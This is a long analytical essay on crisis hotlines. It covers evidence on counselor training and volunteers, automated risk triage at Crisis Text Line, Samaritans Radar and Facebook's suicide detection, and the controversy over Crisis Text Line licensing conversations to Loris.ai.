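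Callers did better even though counselors hardly changed. Gould and her colleagues found that the improvements were associated with behaviors the course teaches, such as exploring reasons for living and finding informal support. These behaviors are a plausible cause, but the randomization doesn't establish that, because counselors weren't assigned to use them on some calls and not on others. The course may also have changed something the checklist didn't measure, such as how calm counselors sounded. Or monitors may sometimes have recognized the course from a counselor's phrasing and rated the caller more generously. Chance alone is a poor explanation, since 23 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one false positive on average, and the study found six significant results.

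The quality of teaching mattered too. Researchers filmed 34 of the trainers and found that most covered at least two-thirds of the material, but only 18 percent of the observed segments showed solidly capable teaching. Role plays were taught worst. When the researchers compared the films with 764 later calls, the trainer's skill predicted what counselors did better than how closely the trainer had followed the manual. Because the researchers tested many combinations, any single correlation is unreliable, but the overall pattern suggests that a center can get little from a well-designed course if the trainer is unskilled.

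*ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports the researchers' recommendation that training stress reasons for living, informal support and risk assessment. ASIST had improved the first two. Penn State calls the evidence from two randomized trials of ASIST mixed, and only one of those trials took place at crisis lines.

### Volunteers and paid professionals

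Crisis lines increasingly require professional degrees, but Mishara, Daigle and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help*, argue that research since the 1960s supports using volunteers. They reanalyzed the 1,431 American calls to compare centers staffed only by volunteers, only by paid professionals, or by both. Volunteer centers assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and respect, and had better outcomes at the end of calls.

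This comparison divided only 14 centers among three types, so an apparent advantage for volunteers could easily come from one well-run center. The researchers also made the comparison after the fact, using calls they had monitored for another purpose. The second study in the paper is more informative because it compared individuals. At five centers in Quebec, observers monitored 1,206 calls taken by 90 volunteers and 39 paid staff, and found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups. Counselors of either kind who had more than 140 hours of experience on calls did better than those with less. Quebec did not require its paid staff to have advanced degrees, so this study provides little evidence about what a degree adds.

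In the Lifeline's 2012 call reports, Gould and colleagues found that volunteers had 59 percent lower odds than paid staff of getting a caller at imminent risk to cooperate on a plan. Those reports covered only the most dangerous calls, while Mishara's team listened to all kinds. Volunteers might be kinder than professionals on ordinary calls and still be less able to handle a call from someone who has already started an attempt.

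Practice could explain much of the disagreement between these findings. In the 2012 data, each extra four-hour shift per week was associated with about 8 percent higher odds of cooperation and 8 percent lower odds of acting without consent. Professional licenses, degrees and years of service showed no clear effect. Volunteers in that study averaged 6.6 hours a week, so reaching 140 hours would take about five months. People who are bad at the work may also leave early, which would make experience look more useful than it is. Even so, the evidence for regular shifts is stronger than the evidence for requiring a license.

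### What ratings within a call cannot show

People tend to call at a bad moment, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later even if they had called nobody. Researchers would need a comparable group whose calls went unanswered to measure how much of the improvement comes from the call, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that. In the ASIST trial, counselors with their center's standard training answered the comparison group's calls. The trial can therefore show whether one kind of training is better than another, but not how much a crisis line helps compared with no line.

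Follow-up interviews only partly show how callers fare after a call. In the 2007 study, researchers interviewed 380 of the 1,085 suicidal callers, or 35 percent. A few weeks after the call, 43.2 percent of them still had suicidal thoughts and nearly 3 percent had made an attempt. The callers who declined an interview or could not be found may have been doing better or much worse.

Deaths are even harder to study. Suppose 1.5 percent of callers eventually die by suicide, the middle of the Los Angeles center's rough estimate, and better training would prevent a fifth of those deaths. A trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 23,000 callers in each group, and researchers would have to trace them for years. The ASIST trial had 1,410 callers in total. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found only two randomized trials in the field by 2020. Only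 one of them, which compared four programs between 2000 and 2002, measured anything after the call.

Newer work includes more studies of the same kind. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 scoping review, found nine studies of telephone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because if distress tends to fall anyway, studies without an untreated group will all find a fall, whether or not the calls helped.

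The way an interviewer asks can also change the answer a lot. In the 2007 study, nearly 12 percent of suicidal callers said, in answer to an open question, that the call had kept them from harm. Gould's *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025) found that 88.1 percent of suicidal callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, and nearly 98 percent said it had helped. *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reported that the research team interviewed 437 people. Crisis lines may have improved, but they are very unlikely to have become seven times as good at saving lives. The true effect could be well below either figure, because some of these callers would have survived anyway. Callers who felt a connection with the counselor, worked with them to solve problems and talked about safety were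 more likely to credit the call. Mishara's observers had noticed a similar pattern.

### Supervision and debriefing

After the first monitoring studies, crisis centers still differed considerably in how often counselors asked about current suicide risk, past suicidal thoughts and past attempts. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* reports this variation in 241 calls monitored live at 10 California hotlines. Callers to hotlines in the Lifeline network were more likely than other callers to be less distressed by the end of the call, which may reflect the network's standards or the kind of center that joins. RAND, the research organization that studied the California hotlines, shortened Gould's monitoring forms partly so that centers could use them to check their own calls.

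Most day-to-day oversight comes from a supervisor or shift leader, who can advise a counselor during a difficult call and talk it over afterward. Counselors do not always have these conversations. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, an Australian study, 110 telephone workers described a shift of about seven calls. Sixty percent had spoken to their support person before starting and 46.4 percent after finishing, but 15.5 percent had not spoken to them at all. Suicide came up in just over half of the calls and was imminent in about 1 percent.

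Debriefing also supports the counselor. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a systematic review, describes a 1993 study in which 80 volunteers rated their stress from 0 to 100. The average was 30 before a shift, 50 during the worst call and 34 afterward. Stress was higher when calls were urgent or long. Most volunteers seem to have recovered quickly, though the average doesn't show whether a few did not.

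But debriefing is a poor way to catch mistakes. A supervisor who hears about a call only from the counselor who took it will learn only about the errors the counselor noticed, and a counselor who forgot to ask about suicide may not realize it. To catch that, someone has to listen to the call or read the transcript and then tell the counselor what they missed. A small trial that began in August 2025 is testing a version of this on a text line run by teenagers. According to its listing on Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, researchers will randomly assign 50 teenage volunteers to two groups. Both will take a course in motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and one group will then also receive feedback on their performance and guided practice.

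## Machines begin to sort and detect distress, 2013 to 2019

Better training helps callers only after someone answers. Crisis Text Line opened in 2013 and soon began using software to decide which waiting people to answer first. Within a few years, Samaritans and Facebook were applying similar software to people who had not contacted a crisis service.

### Reordering the queue at Crisis Text Line

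The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using data to help people in distress get help faster* reports that counselors at first read through the waiting messages and made a gut decision about who needed help most, which was slow. The first automated version used a list of 50 words, chosen mostly by instinct. If one of them appeared in a texter's opening messages, the software marked the conversation "code orange" and moved it to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's July 2017 post *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes the errors this caused. The software moved someone who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the front, but not someone who described an attempt without using a listed word.

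The next version learned from past conversations. Counselors filled in a survey after each one, and engineers compared the opening messages of texters whom counselors had rated high-risk with everyone else's. They scored each word or short phrase by its pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [P(high risk given the phrase) / P(high risk)].

Suppose 2 percent of all texters are high-risk, but 8 percent of those who use a certain phrase are. The ratio is four, and because its logarithm is positive, the phrase counts as a warning sign.

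Some of the warning signs were surprising. Crisis Text Line's founder told the Mack Institute at the Wharton School that texters who mentioned being in the military were twice as likely to have a conversation that led to a 911 call as those who wrote that they wanted to kill themselves. Experience Magazine reported that a crying-face emoji was four times as likely as the word "suicide" to appear in conversations where a counselor called emergency services. That figure is harder to interpret because people send crying faces about all sorts of things, so it is only informative if the emoji is rarer in other conversations.

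Crisis Text Line reported that the model was 90.2 percent accurate in a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, with 52 percent fewer false alarms and 13 percent fewer misses than the word list. The accuracy figure means little by itself, because if fewer than one texter in ten was at imminent risk, software that never flagged anybody would also have been right more than 90 percent of the time. The drop in both kinds of error is better evidence that the model improved on the word list.

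Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later version, which used neural networks, identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk. The post does not report how many other people the system flagged. The models learned from counselors' ratings, so they predicted what a counselor would conclude, not who would attempt suicide. This matters less for ordering a queue than for sending an ambulance, because people in the queue next talk with a counselor, who can find out more.

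Crisis Text Line said it could reach 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes. After the 2016 presidential election, it reached them in an average of 39 seconds, although volume was four times normal according to an interview in Caring Magazine and eight times normal according to the organization's own *Data Philosophy*. Neither account gives how long high-risk texters would have waited without the software. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that waits fell for other texters too. Reordering a queue can't shorten everyone's wait, so waits probably fell because counselors no longer had to read all the waiting messages.

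The case for sorting is strong when a service cannot answer everyone promptly. In 2020, the Lifeline responded to only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. At those rates, answering people in order of arrival would leave some of the most urgent messages unanswered. Crisis Text Line compared its approach to an emergency room, which treats a gunshot wound before a broken leg.

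Mistakes in ordering a queue also do relatively little harm. Someone flagged by mistake gets help sooner than necessary, which delays other people a little. Someone the software misses still has a place in line, though they may give up before a counselor reaches them. People who take a while to mention suicide may be most at risk of this, since the model used only the opening messages.

Crisis Text Line kept the system and planned to extend it to reassess risk during a conversation. Other services adopted the idea. Medical Xpress (2024) described CMD-1, a model that sorted chat messages with 97 percent sensitivity and specificity and helped cut response times from over ten hours to ten minutes. Its developers let the clinical teams choose the score at which a message counted as a crisis. This seems right, because the choice depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle and how bad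 a delay would be.

### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans had built its service around people who chose to call. On October 29, 2014, it launched Samaritans Radar, a free web application designed to look for signs of distress among people who had not chosen to call.

When a Twitter user signed up for Samaritans Radar, the app searched the public posts of everyone that user followed for certain words and phrases. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post, asked whether they were worried and offered guidance on how to help. Samaritans described this as a second chance to see a friend's post the subscriber might have missed. The people whose posts were searched received no notice. By the day after the launch, the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*.

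ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported that anyone who objected could opt out by sending Samaritans a direct message. But they had to know the app existed and identify themselves to the organization they wanted to avoid.

Samaritans argued that subscribers could already see these posts, so the app revealed nothing new. In a November 4 statement, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), it also denied being legally responsible for the data. The first argument has some force, since a friend on Twitter might have seen the same words and worried. But an email from a suicide prevention charity also tells the recipient that this person may be in trouble, and the recipient might be an employer, a former partner or a bully.

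Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk to each other. They said monitoring would make people censor themselves and so weaken an existing source of support. Samaritans suspended the app on November 7, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting the data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, rejected Samaritans' legal defense in a letter of December 2014, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) published in full. The ICO held that Samaritans was responsible for the data because it had decided what the app would do. The charity had stored flagged posts and a running count of flags for each person, and some of this data probably revealed information about health. The ICO also held that an organization could not use a post however it liked just because the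 post was public. It thought people were unlikely to reasonably expect their words to trigger an alert, and concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law.

The letter also cited press reports that only 4 percent of alerts were genuine. Samaritans had spent a year on development and consulted academic linguists, but most of the people who tested the app had some connection to the project. Samaritans had not carried out a full privacy assessment, partly because it assumed public posts raised no privacy issue. The ICO had received no complaint that anyone had suffered damage, so the case against Radar rests on the risks it created and the distress people reported at being watched. No evidence emerged that the app had saved anyone, but it ran for only nine days, which was too short a time to tell.

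### Facebook and the police

Facebook users had long been able to report a friend's worrying post, which trained staff would then review. In 2017, after several people had livestreamed their suicides, the company began using software to find such posts without waiting for a report.

Keywords were a poor way to detect suicide risk because people say things like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself." Engineers needed examples of real danger and of language that only resembled it, and they had both in user-reported posts that reviewers had either judged serious or dismissed. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the dismissed reports were especially useful because they were full of jokes and exaggerations that other users had taken seriously.

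Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains the resulting system. One model gave each phrase in a post a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it was more common in serious cases or dismissed ones. A second did the same for comments. Their scores, and details such as the hour and day of the week, went into a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Engineers later added neural networks. If the final score was high enough, the post went to a reviewer, who could show the author sources of support or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact the local authorities.

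Friends' comments were among the strongest signals. "Tell me where you are" suggested more danger than "Call anytime." Using them probably made the system more accurate, but it may have worked worst for people whose distress nobody had noticed.

Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, announced that Facebook would extend detection beyond the United States, and said detection had led to over 100 wellness checks in a month. In a wellness check, police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. By September 2018 the total was over 1,000. Two months later, the company reported 3,500 checks for the past year, or about ten a day, and MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) attributed them to the software. The jump is large enough that the two totals may measure different things, and the later one might, for example,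 include posts that users reported.

These figures count how often Facebook asked for help, not how often the person was in danger or what happened when the police arrived. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, published in December 2018, reported that the company did not track outcomes, citing privacy. This is a poor reason, because police departments could have returned counts of how many people they found in danger, found safe or took to a hospital, without names.

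The newspaper obtained four police reports instead. In one case, Facebook gave officers the location of a man whom two other callers couldn't locate, and the police credited the company with helping to find him. In two others, Facebook called after officers had already reached the person. In the fourth, an Ohio woman denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officer told her that she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody. Four reports are too few to show how common any of these results was, but they do show that a Facebook employee's judgment could lead to a psychiatric evaluation that the person didn't want.

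Experts disagreed about the program. John Draper, the Lifeline's director, praised Facebook as "way ahead of the pack", though the nonprofit that ran the Lifeline had received money from the company. The psychiatrist John Torous called the program "black box medicine" because outsiders couldn't tell what the software detected or whether the response suited the risk. Mason Marks, a health law scholar, argued that the program amounted to practicing medicine and that regulators should require evidence of safety and effectiveness. A Facebook spokeswoman denied that it was health screening.

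Meanwhile, the Department of Veterans Affairs was scanning veterans' medical records for suicide risk and offering appointments to those it identified. Preliminary results showed fewer deaths among participants than among other veterans. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the department was at least measuring deaths.

Users could opt out of Facebook's detection only by not posting or by deleting their accounts. The company did not introduce it in the European Union, where the law gives extra protection to health data. In early 2019, Facebook approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees the company for the EU, about introducing detection there. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook claimed a public interest exemption, while the commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards and suggested consulting public health authorities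 first.

As a compromise, from November 2020 Facebook and Instagram could use the software in the EU to make posts less visible or remove them, but could not send what it found to human reviewers. Instagram said regulators might regard a reviewer's decision as a "mental health assessment", according to LBC's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. A European user's post could therefore disappear without anyone at the company considering whether its author needed help, and friends who might have responded could miss it. An update to Mosseri's *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) says that human review of these posts began in the UK in April 2022 but was still unavailable in the EU.

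The program grew elsewhere. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025, about 52 a day, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Meta did not report the outcomes of these referrals, and said it was building the same ability for conversations with its chatbot.

### Whether asking for help is consent to detection

People text a crisis line to get help from strangers. Ranking their messages by urgency serves that purpose, and most texters would probably expect it even if they never read the terms of service. People who post on Twitter or Facebook are usually writing for friends or followers, so the ICO's question about reasonable expectations can have a different answer there, even if the words and the software are identical.

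How often a flag is right also depends on how many of the people screened are in danger. In the example from the first section, one person in 10,000 was in danger, so a flag that multiplied the odds by ten was right about once in a thousand times. If one in 50 people who text a crisis line were in danger, the same flag would be right about one time in six. Good results at a crisis line are therefore weak evidence that a model will work on a social network, where more of the flags will be wrong and a wrong flag may bring the police.

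Consent to sorting does not easily extend to detection. Suppose a woman texts a crisis line in March and posts something bleak on Facebook in June. In March she agreed, at most, to let the line read and rank that conversation. The line could have asked to watch her posts too, and she might have said yes, but that would be a separate agreement. People who have never contacted a line have not consented even to sorting.

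Texters whose conversations train a model can't consent for the people it is later used on. This could easily become a practical issue, because the same techniques work on crisis conversations and social media posts. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, classified both crisis counseling conversations and Reddit posts by the type of mental health problem. The texters' own consent is also weaker than it looks. Danah Boyd, a former board chair of Crisis Text Line, wrote that people in crisis "were not consenting to be studied", whatever the terms allowed. Eysenbach (2025) quotes her in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, which discusses the line's later sharing of data with a company.

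Detection needs a different justification, and the most plausible is that it prevents deaths among people who would never ask for help. This is a serious argument, because requiring consent would exclude all of them. People accept something similar from friends, who may call the police about a frightening post without asking the person who wrote it. But a friend knows that person and was part of the intended audience, while Facebook scanned the posts of everyone it could. The case for detection therefore depends heavily on whether it works, so Facebook's failure to track outcomes is more damaging than the same failure would be in a system that sorts a queue.

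Some people belong to both groups. Crisis Text Line let people reach its counselors through Facebook Messenger. *How Smart Tech Tried to Solve the Mental Health Crisis* (Bedor Hiland, 2022) points out that Crisis Text Line's terms, as of February 2022, left the handling of their data on Messenger to Facebook's own policies. These people had asked a counselor for help, but probably few of them thought they were also agreeing to whatever Facebook might do with the conversation.

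## Crisis Text Line and Loris: commercial use of crisis conversations, 2018 to 2025

In January 2018, Crisis Text Line licensed its conversations with people in crisis to Loris.ai, a for-profit company that it had helped create and partly owned. Loris was building customer service software. Crisis Text Line removed names and other identifying details from the conversations and never hid its connection with the company. But few people objected in public until Politico reported on the arrangement four years later. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within three days of the report.

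### How the conversations reached Loris

A text line has to store conversations because a texter may return hours later or a new counselor may take over. Crisis Text Line also used the stored conversations to train counselors and to decide which waiting texters to answer first. It had exchanged 219 million messages by January 2022, according to *Suicide hotline shares data with own for-profit, raising ethics concerns* in Becker's Hospital Review. The organization claimed to have the largest mental health dataset in the world.

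In February 2016, Crisis Text Line's website promised researchers that there would be no commercial use of its data, "Never ever ever." By July 29, 2017, the promise had disappeared from the site. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, documents the change from archived web pages in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024). He also cites public records that date the creation of Loris to November 16, 2017, and its license to January 10, 2018.

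danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member who voted for the decision, gives the fullest account of it in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). She writes that the idea began with volunteers who said their training also helped them at work. Nancy Lublin, the organization's founder and chief executive, proposed selling such training to companies. The board worried that this would distract from the crisis service, so it let her start a separate company, Loris, in which Crisis Text Line kept a significant share and the right to a board seat. The board refused to give Loris full access to Crisis Text Line's systems but approved controlled access to scrubbed conversations, under an agreement modeled on the one for academic researchers.

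According to Silicon Republic's summary of Politico's findings, Loris also pledged to share some of its revenue with Crisis Text Line, and the two organizations had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half. In *What is Loris.ai?*, an undated promotional text, Crisis Text Line says of Loris, "We literally own it," and describes itself as the majority shareholder.

As boyd remembers it, the data was solely for building training models that would improve mental health more broadly. But when Loris launched its website in March 2018, two months after getting the license, it already offered a trial version of customer service software. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reported that Loris later advertised that its products would "boost empathy AND bottom line", with testimonials from the ride company Lyft and the meal company Freshly. Either the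 board had misunderstood the plan or the plan had changed quickly.

Crisis Text Line says Loris last accessed its data in early 2020. That June, employees raised serious concerns about how the organization was run, and boyd became board chair. The board froze the agreement with Loris but did not end it, intending to reconsider it once a new chief executive was in place.

### A volunteer objects

Reierson began volunteering in April 2020 and learned about Loris while volunteering. He believed that people in crisis could not meaningfully agree to this use of their words, and that the company was taking advantage of volunteers' goodwill. In his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021), he says managers warned him that he would be dismissed if he kept raising the subject. In August 2021 he tried to post a paper about it in a discussion space for volunteers and staff,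 and within hours he lost his login. He also wrote to the board, and boyd replied that it had already considered the issue and that his campaign could cause harm.

The petition asked Crisis Text Line to stop making money from conversations, let volunteers and staff discuss the matter safely, and adopt a public code of data ethics written with people who had been in crisis. Some volunteers who saw it were shocked to learn that Loris existed, according to Raicu's *Crisis Data*, a case study from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Their surprise is decent evidence against the claim that the relationship was open. Crisis Text Line had announced it, but if trained volunteers who used the platform every week missed the news, most texters surely did too.

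Politico published its investigation on Friday, January 28, 2022. The following Monday, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked Crisis Text Line in a letter to end the arrangement "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines", as Popular Science reported. The FCC helps run the national Lifeline, a separate service, and Carr's letter was a request. That evening, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked the company to delete the data it held. In March, Carr also asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how Crisis Text Line obtained consent.

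The announcement changed little for people texting that week, because Loris had not used the data for two years. It mattered more to people who had texted before 2020, whose conversations Loris might still hold.

### Why removing names may not be enough

Crisis Text Line's main defense was that nobody could identify the people in the conversations. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, the organization listed what its software removed, including names, addresses, cities, zip codes, email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles. It said the software was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little.

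Software of this kind can recognize a phone number easily, but a crisis conversation is largely a story about someone's life, and a story can identify a person without naming them. Suppose a texter mentions that she is 16, swims for her school, has a father who is a firefighter and lost her brother last year. The United States has about 4 million 16-year-olds. If one in 50 swims for a school, one in 150 has a firefighter for a father and one in 2,000 lost a brother in the past year, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of 16-year-olds who fit all of them is

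4,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/150 × 1/2,000 ≈ 0.27.

So she is probably the only one. I made up the three fractions, and real details are often related, but a handful of ordinary facts can narrow millions of people down to one. Deleting those facts would protect her better but remove much of what makes the conversation worth studying, since her brother's death may be the reason she texted.

A reader would need another source, such as a local news report, a public post or personal acquaintance, to attach a name to the story. An engineer at Loris would rarely have a reason to look, but a classmate who saw the text might recognize her immediately. The danger therefore depends heavily on who can read the conversations and whether they can copy them. This was boyd's view too. She wrote that researchers worked under contracts and with restricted access because scrubbing might fail.

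Scrubbing also misses more identifying details as a dataset grows. If the software left an identifying detail in one message in 10,000, about 22,000 messages in a collection of 219 million would still contain one. Crisis Text Line did not announce how many conversations Loris had received, so outsiders can't make the same estimate for the licensed data.

Neither Reierson nor the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed to a texter whom anyone had identified. The risk was real, but nobody outside Crisis Text Line could say how large it was. Crisis Text Line tried to reassure people by quoting EPIC's earlier description of it as "a model steward of personal data". EPIC (2022) objected that this praise came from a 2018 letter supporting the line's request for phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based the letter on a conversation about how the organization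 scrubbed data for academics. EPIC had not tested the software, and nobody had mentioned Loris.

EPIC's deeper objection was that the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, and that no technique or legal wording could make this acceptable. This objection would apply even if the scrubbing were perfect. People can reasonably object to how others use their words even when nobody can identify them and the use does them no further harm. A patient, for example, might object to a doctor selling an anonymous account of their breakdown to an advertising agency. The patient's objection would be much weaker if they had agreed to the sale.

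### Terms of service as consent

Crisis Text Line argued that texters had agreed to data sharing. Its automated first reply told them, "By texting further with us, you agree to our Terms", and linked to a long document that did allow it. But boyd, who later wrote that "A ToS is not consent", had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read the terms.

She had defended other uses of the conversations on grounds other than consent. She thought it would be unethical not to learn from past conversations when training counselors, because the next texter would get worse help. This is a strong argument for using the conversations in training. Each texter benefits from what counselors learned from earlier texters, and most would probably be happy to help the next person. The argument also supports research reasonably well if the findings improve crisis care. It doesn't justify using the conversations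 for customer service software, which mainly benefits companies and their customers.

One reason boyd gave for voting for Loris was that if it could teach many people the skills of a crisis counselor, fewer might need a crisis line. That hope was related to the texters' interests, though calming an angry customer is only distantly related to preventing a suicide. She wrote that she would not have voted for Loris if she had known then what she knew by 2022.

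WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* proposed testing consent by asking whether people would have kept texting if the first reply had told them plainly that the conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. If many would have stopped, their agreement to the terms depended on not knowing what the terms contained.

Some would have continued anyway because they badly needed help. A clearer notice would solve only part of the problem, because a person who must agree before reaching a counselor is not very free to refuse. Crisis Text Line also had a legitimate worry about putting obstacles in front of someone who might be suicidal. It could avoid both problems by using the optional survey it already offers after a conversation to ask texters for permission to use the conversation elsewhere. Many people would not answer, and those who did might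 be the ones who felt better, which would distort research about the people in the worst trouble. That is a serious problem for research, but it hardly justifies giving a software company the conversations without asking.

Texters could also have their data deleted by sending a code word, which was another partial remedy. Counselors learned to explain this to anyone who asked, but people had to know to ask. Children text the line too, and Reierson pointed out that research on minors normally has stricter rules.

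Volunteers wrote the other half of every conversation, so Reierson considered himself a research subject as well. In July 2022, he asked the organization's lawyers whether they believed volunteers had consented to research, but received no answer. Dena Trujillo, the chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that volunteers had always had to accept a general policy disclosing that anonymized data was shared with researchers. She dates a separate policy for volunteers to 2021, while Reierson first found one posted in October 2022. Whichever date is right, agreeing to research does not imply agreeing to the use of one's conversations for commercial software.

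### Whether the service needed the money

The financial argument for Loris deserves more sympathy than it got in 2022. Texters pay nothing, and boyd described donors who constantly wanted the organization to find other income. Insurance companies might have paid, but many texters had no insurance, and the insurers really wanted the data. Large technology companies sent their users to the line but often contributed little or nothing. Other groups offered to buy the conversations outright, and the board refused. A stake in Loris looked like a way to earn money without selling the conversations.

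Licensing the data differed from selling it because Crisis Text Line kept control of the data. But it still gave a company access to conversations in return for shares and a promise of revenue, and I doubt many texters would have cared about the difference.

Critics noted that the organization was well funded. Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022) reported revenue of $49 million in 2020. That figure makes it harder to justify leaving the license in place afterward, but it doesn't show that the board's original worry was unreasonable, because the board could not have known it when it approved Loris. The accounts in Crisis Text Line (2025) show about $37.7 million in combined government grants and contributions for 2024, so the service has survived without income from Loris.

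Trujillo writes that Crisis Text Line received no financial gain from sharing data and insights with Loris. If so, the texters' conversations did not help fund crisis care. The arrangement might still have been worth trying if only money had been at risk, but it also risked people's willingness to confide in a crisis line.

Lublin's double role made it harder to judge whether the deal was fair. Reierson objected that she was in charge on both sides. According to boyd, the board debated the proposal and rejected parts of it, so Lublin did not make the deal alone. Still, when a charity's founder proposes a company that she will run, the directors need advice from people with no stake in pleasing her. Crisis Text Line already had such a group but used it for a different purpose.

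### The rules for researchers

Between 2016 and 2017, Crisis Text Line ran a pilot program that let university researchers study its conversations. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. The organization formed a data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions, with expertise including data security, psychology and research ethics. More than 100 teams applied for access, and 20 got it.

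Staff first reviewed each application for its value, feasibility and risks to texters, and then the ethics committee reviewed it. Each team also needed approval from its university's institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. The researcher and the university signed a data use agreement. Crisis Text Line then prepared a dataset containing only what the project required, obscuring details such as the name of a texter's university. It also checked manuscripts before publication for anything that might expose a texter or stigmatize a vulnerable group.

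The license to Loris had some of the same technical safeguards, but it differed on more basic points.

| | University researchers | Loris |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research only, with no plans to make money from it | Customer service software |
| Who approved it | Staff, ethics committee and university review board | Crisis Text Line's board of directors |
| How access worked | Through a virtual computer that blocked copying and exporting | Through a "secure environment" that Crisis Text Line controlled |
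| Time limit | Up to one year | License from January 2018, with last access in early 2020 |
| Who stood behind the user | A university that accepted liability | No university; the company and the crisis line shared a chief executive |

A researcher who proposed the Loris project would have failed the criterion in the table's first row. Yet in January 2022, Crisis Text Line cited the paper by Pisani and colleagues in support of its data practices. The paper endorsed the organization's privacy protections, but its rules barred the kind of use people were complaining about. Some of its authors were also current or former Crisis Text Line staff, so it was not an outside audit.

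The pilot cost about $900,000. Hosting the data for a single team cost roughly $500 a month, and supporting the researchers took more staff time than expected. Crisis Text Line replaced the pilot with a few long-term research partners and short residencies at its own offices. Other organizations that want to share crisis data safely will probably face similar costs, and cheaper arrangements may cost less partly because fewer people check them.

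Pisani and colleagues also report that the organization considered creating a separate company to manage data for researchers but decided against it. When the paper appeared in January 2019, Loris had held its license for a year. The statement was accurate because Loris was a different kind of company, but a reader would not have guessed that a spinoff with access to the conversations already existed.

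### What the ethics committee did not know

Members of the data ethics committee say nobody told them about Loris. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published the paper, investigated after Reierson complained. Its *Correction* (2024) reports that two authors, both leaders at Crisis Text Line, knew about the license when they submitted the paper, and that the others did not. One was Bob Filbin, the chief data scientist, who had also chaired the ethics committee. The journal found no evidence that any author had profited. It updated the paper's disclosures but did not retract the paper.

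Timing partly explains the silence. According to Trujillo, the committee had been reviewing applications for the pilot, which ended months before Loris was created. But Crisis Text Line continued to list a data, ethics and research advisory board on its website until early February 2022. The public could easily have assumed that these experts oversaw all uses of the data, when they could review only what the organization chose to bring them.

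An ethics committee needs a broader mandate than this to prevent another Loris. It would have to approve any secondary use in advance, including uses by subsidiaries and business partners, and its members would need to hear about contracts before the organization signed them. Directors could still overrule the committee, but they would have to do so knowingly. An outside chair would also help, because Filbin worked for the organization whose plans the committee might have wanted to question.

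Reierson makes a related criticism of the 2019 paper, which is that its rules were voluntary and nothing except public opinion stopped Crisis Text Line from dropping them. He argues that the paper could have recommended a code that prohibited commercial use. He also thinks that university review boards may have approved research based on misleading assurances, since Crisis Text Line had promised never to commercialize the data they were assessing.

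Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reply in *Science and Ethics Advance Through Publication, Critique, and Refinement* that Loris was outside their subject, because they had written about noncommercial research and the company did not exist during the pilot. They accept that the terms of service could have been simpler but maintain that their approach was ethical, and note that review boards often do not count the study of de-identified records as research on human subjects. They also deny that unpaid service on an advisory board was a conflict of interest, though most of them agreed that disclosing it would do no harm. Reierson was not satisfied, and *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025), a blog post on the exchange, quotes his charge that they "fail the moment" by not criticizing the organization.

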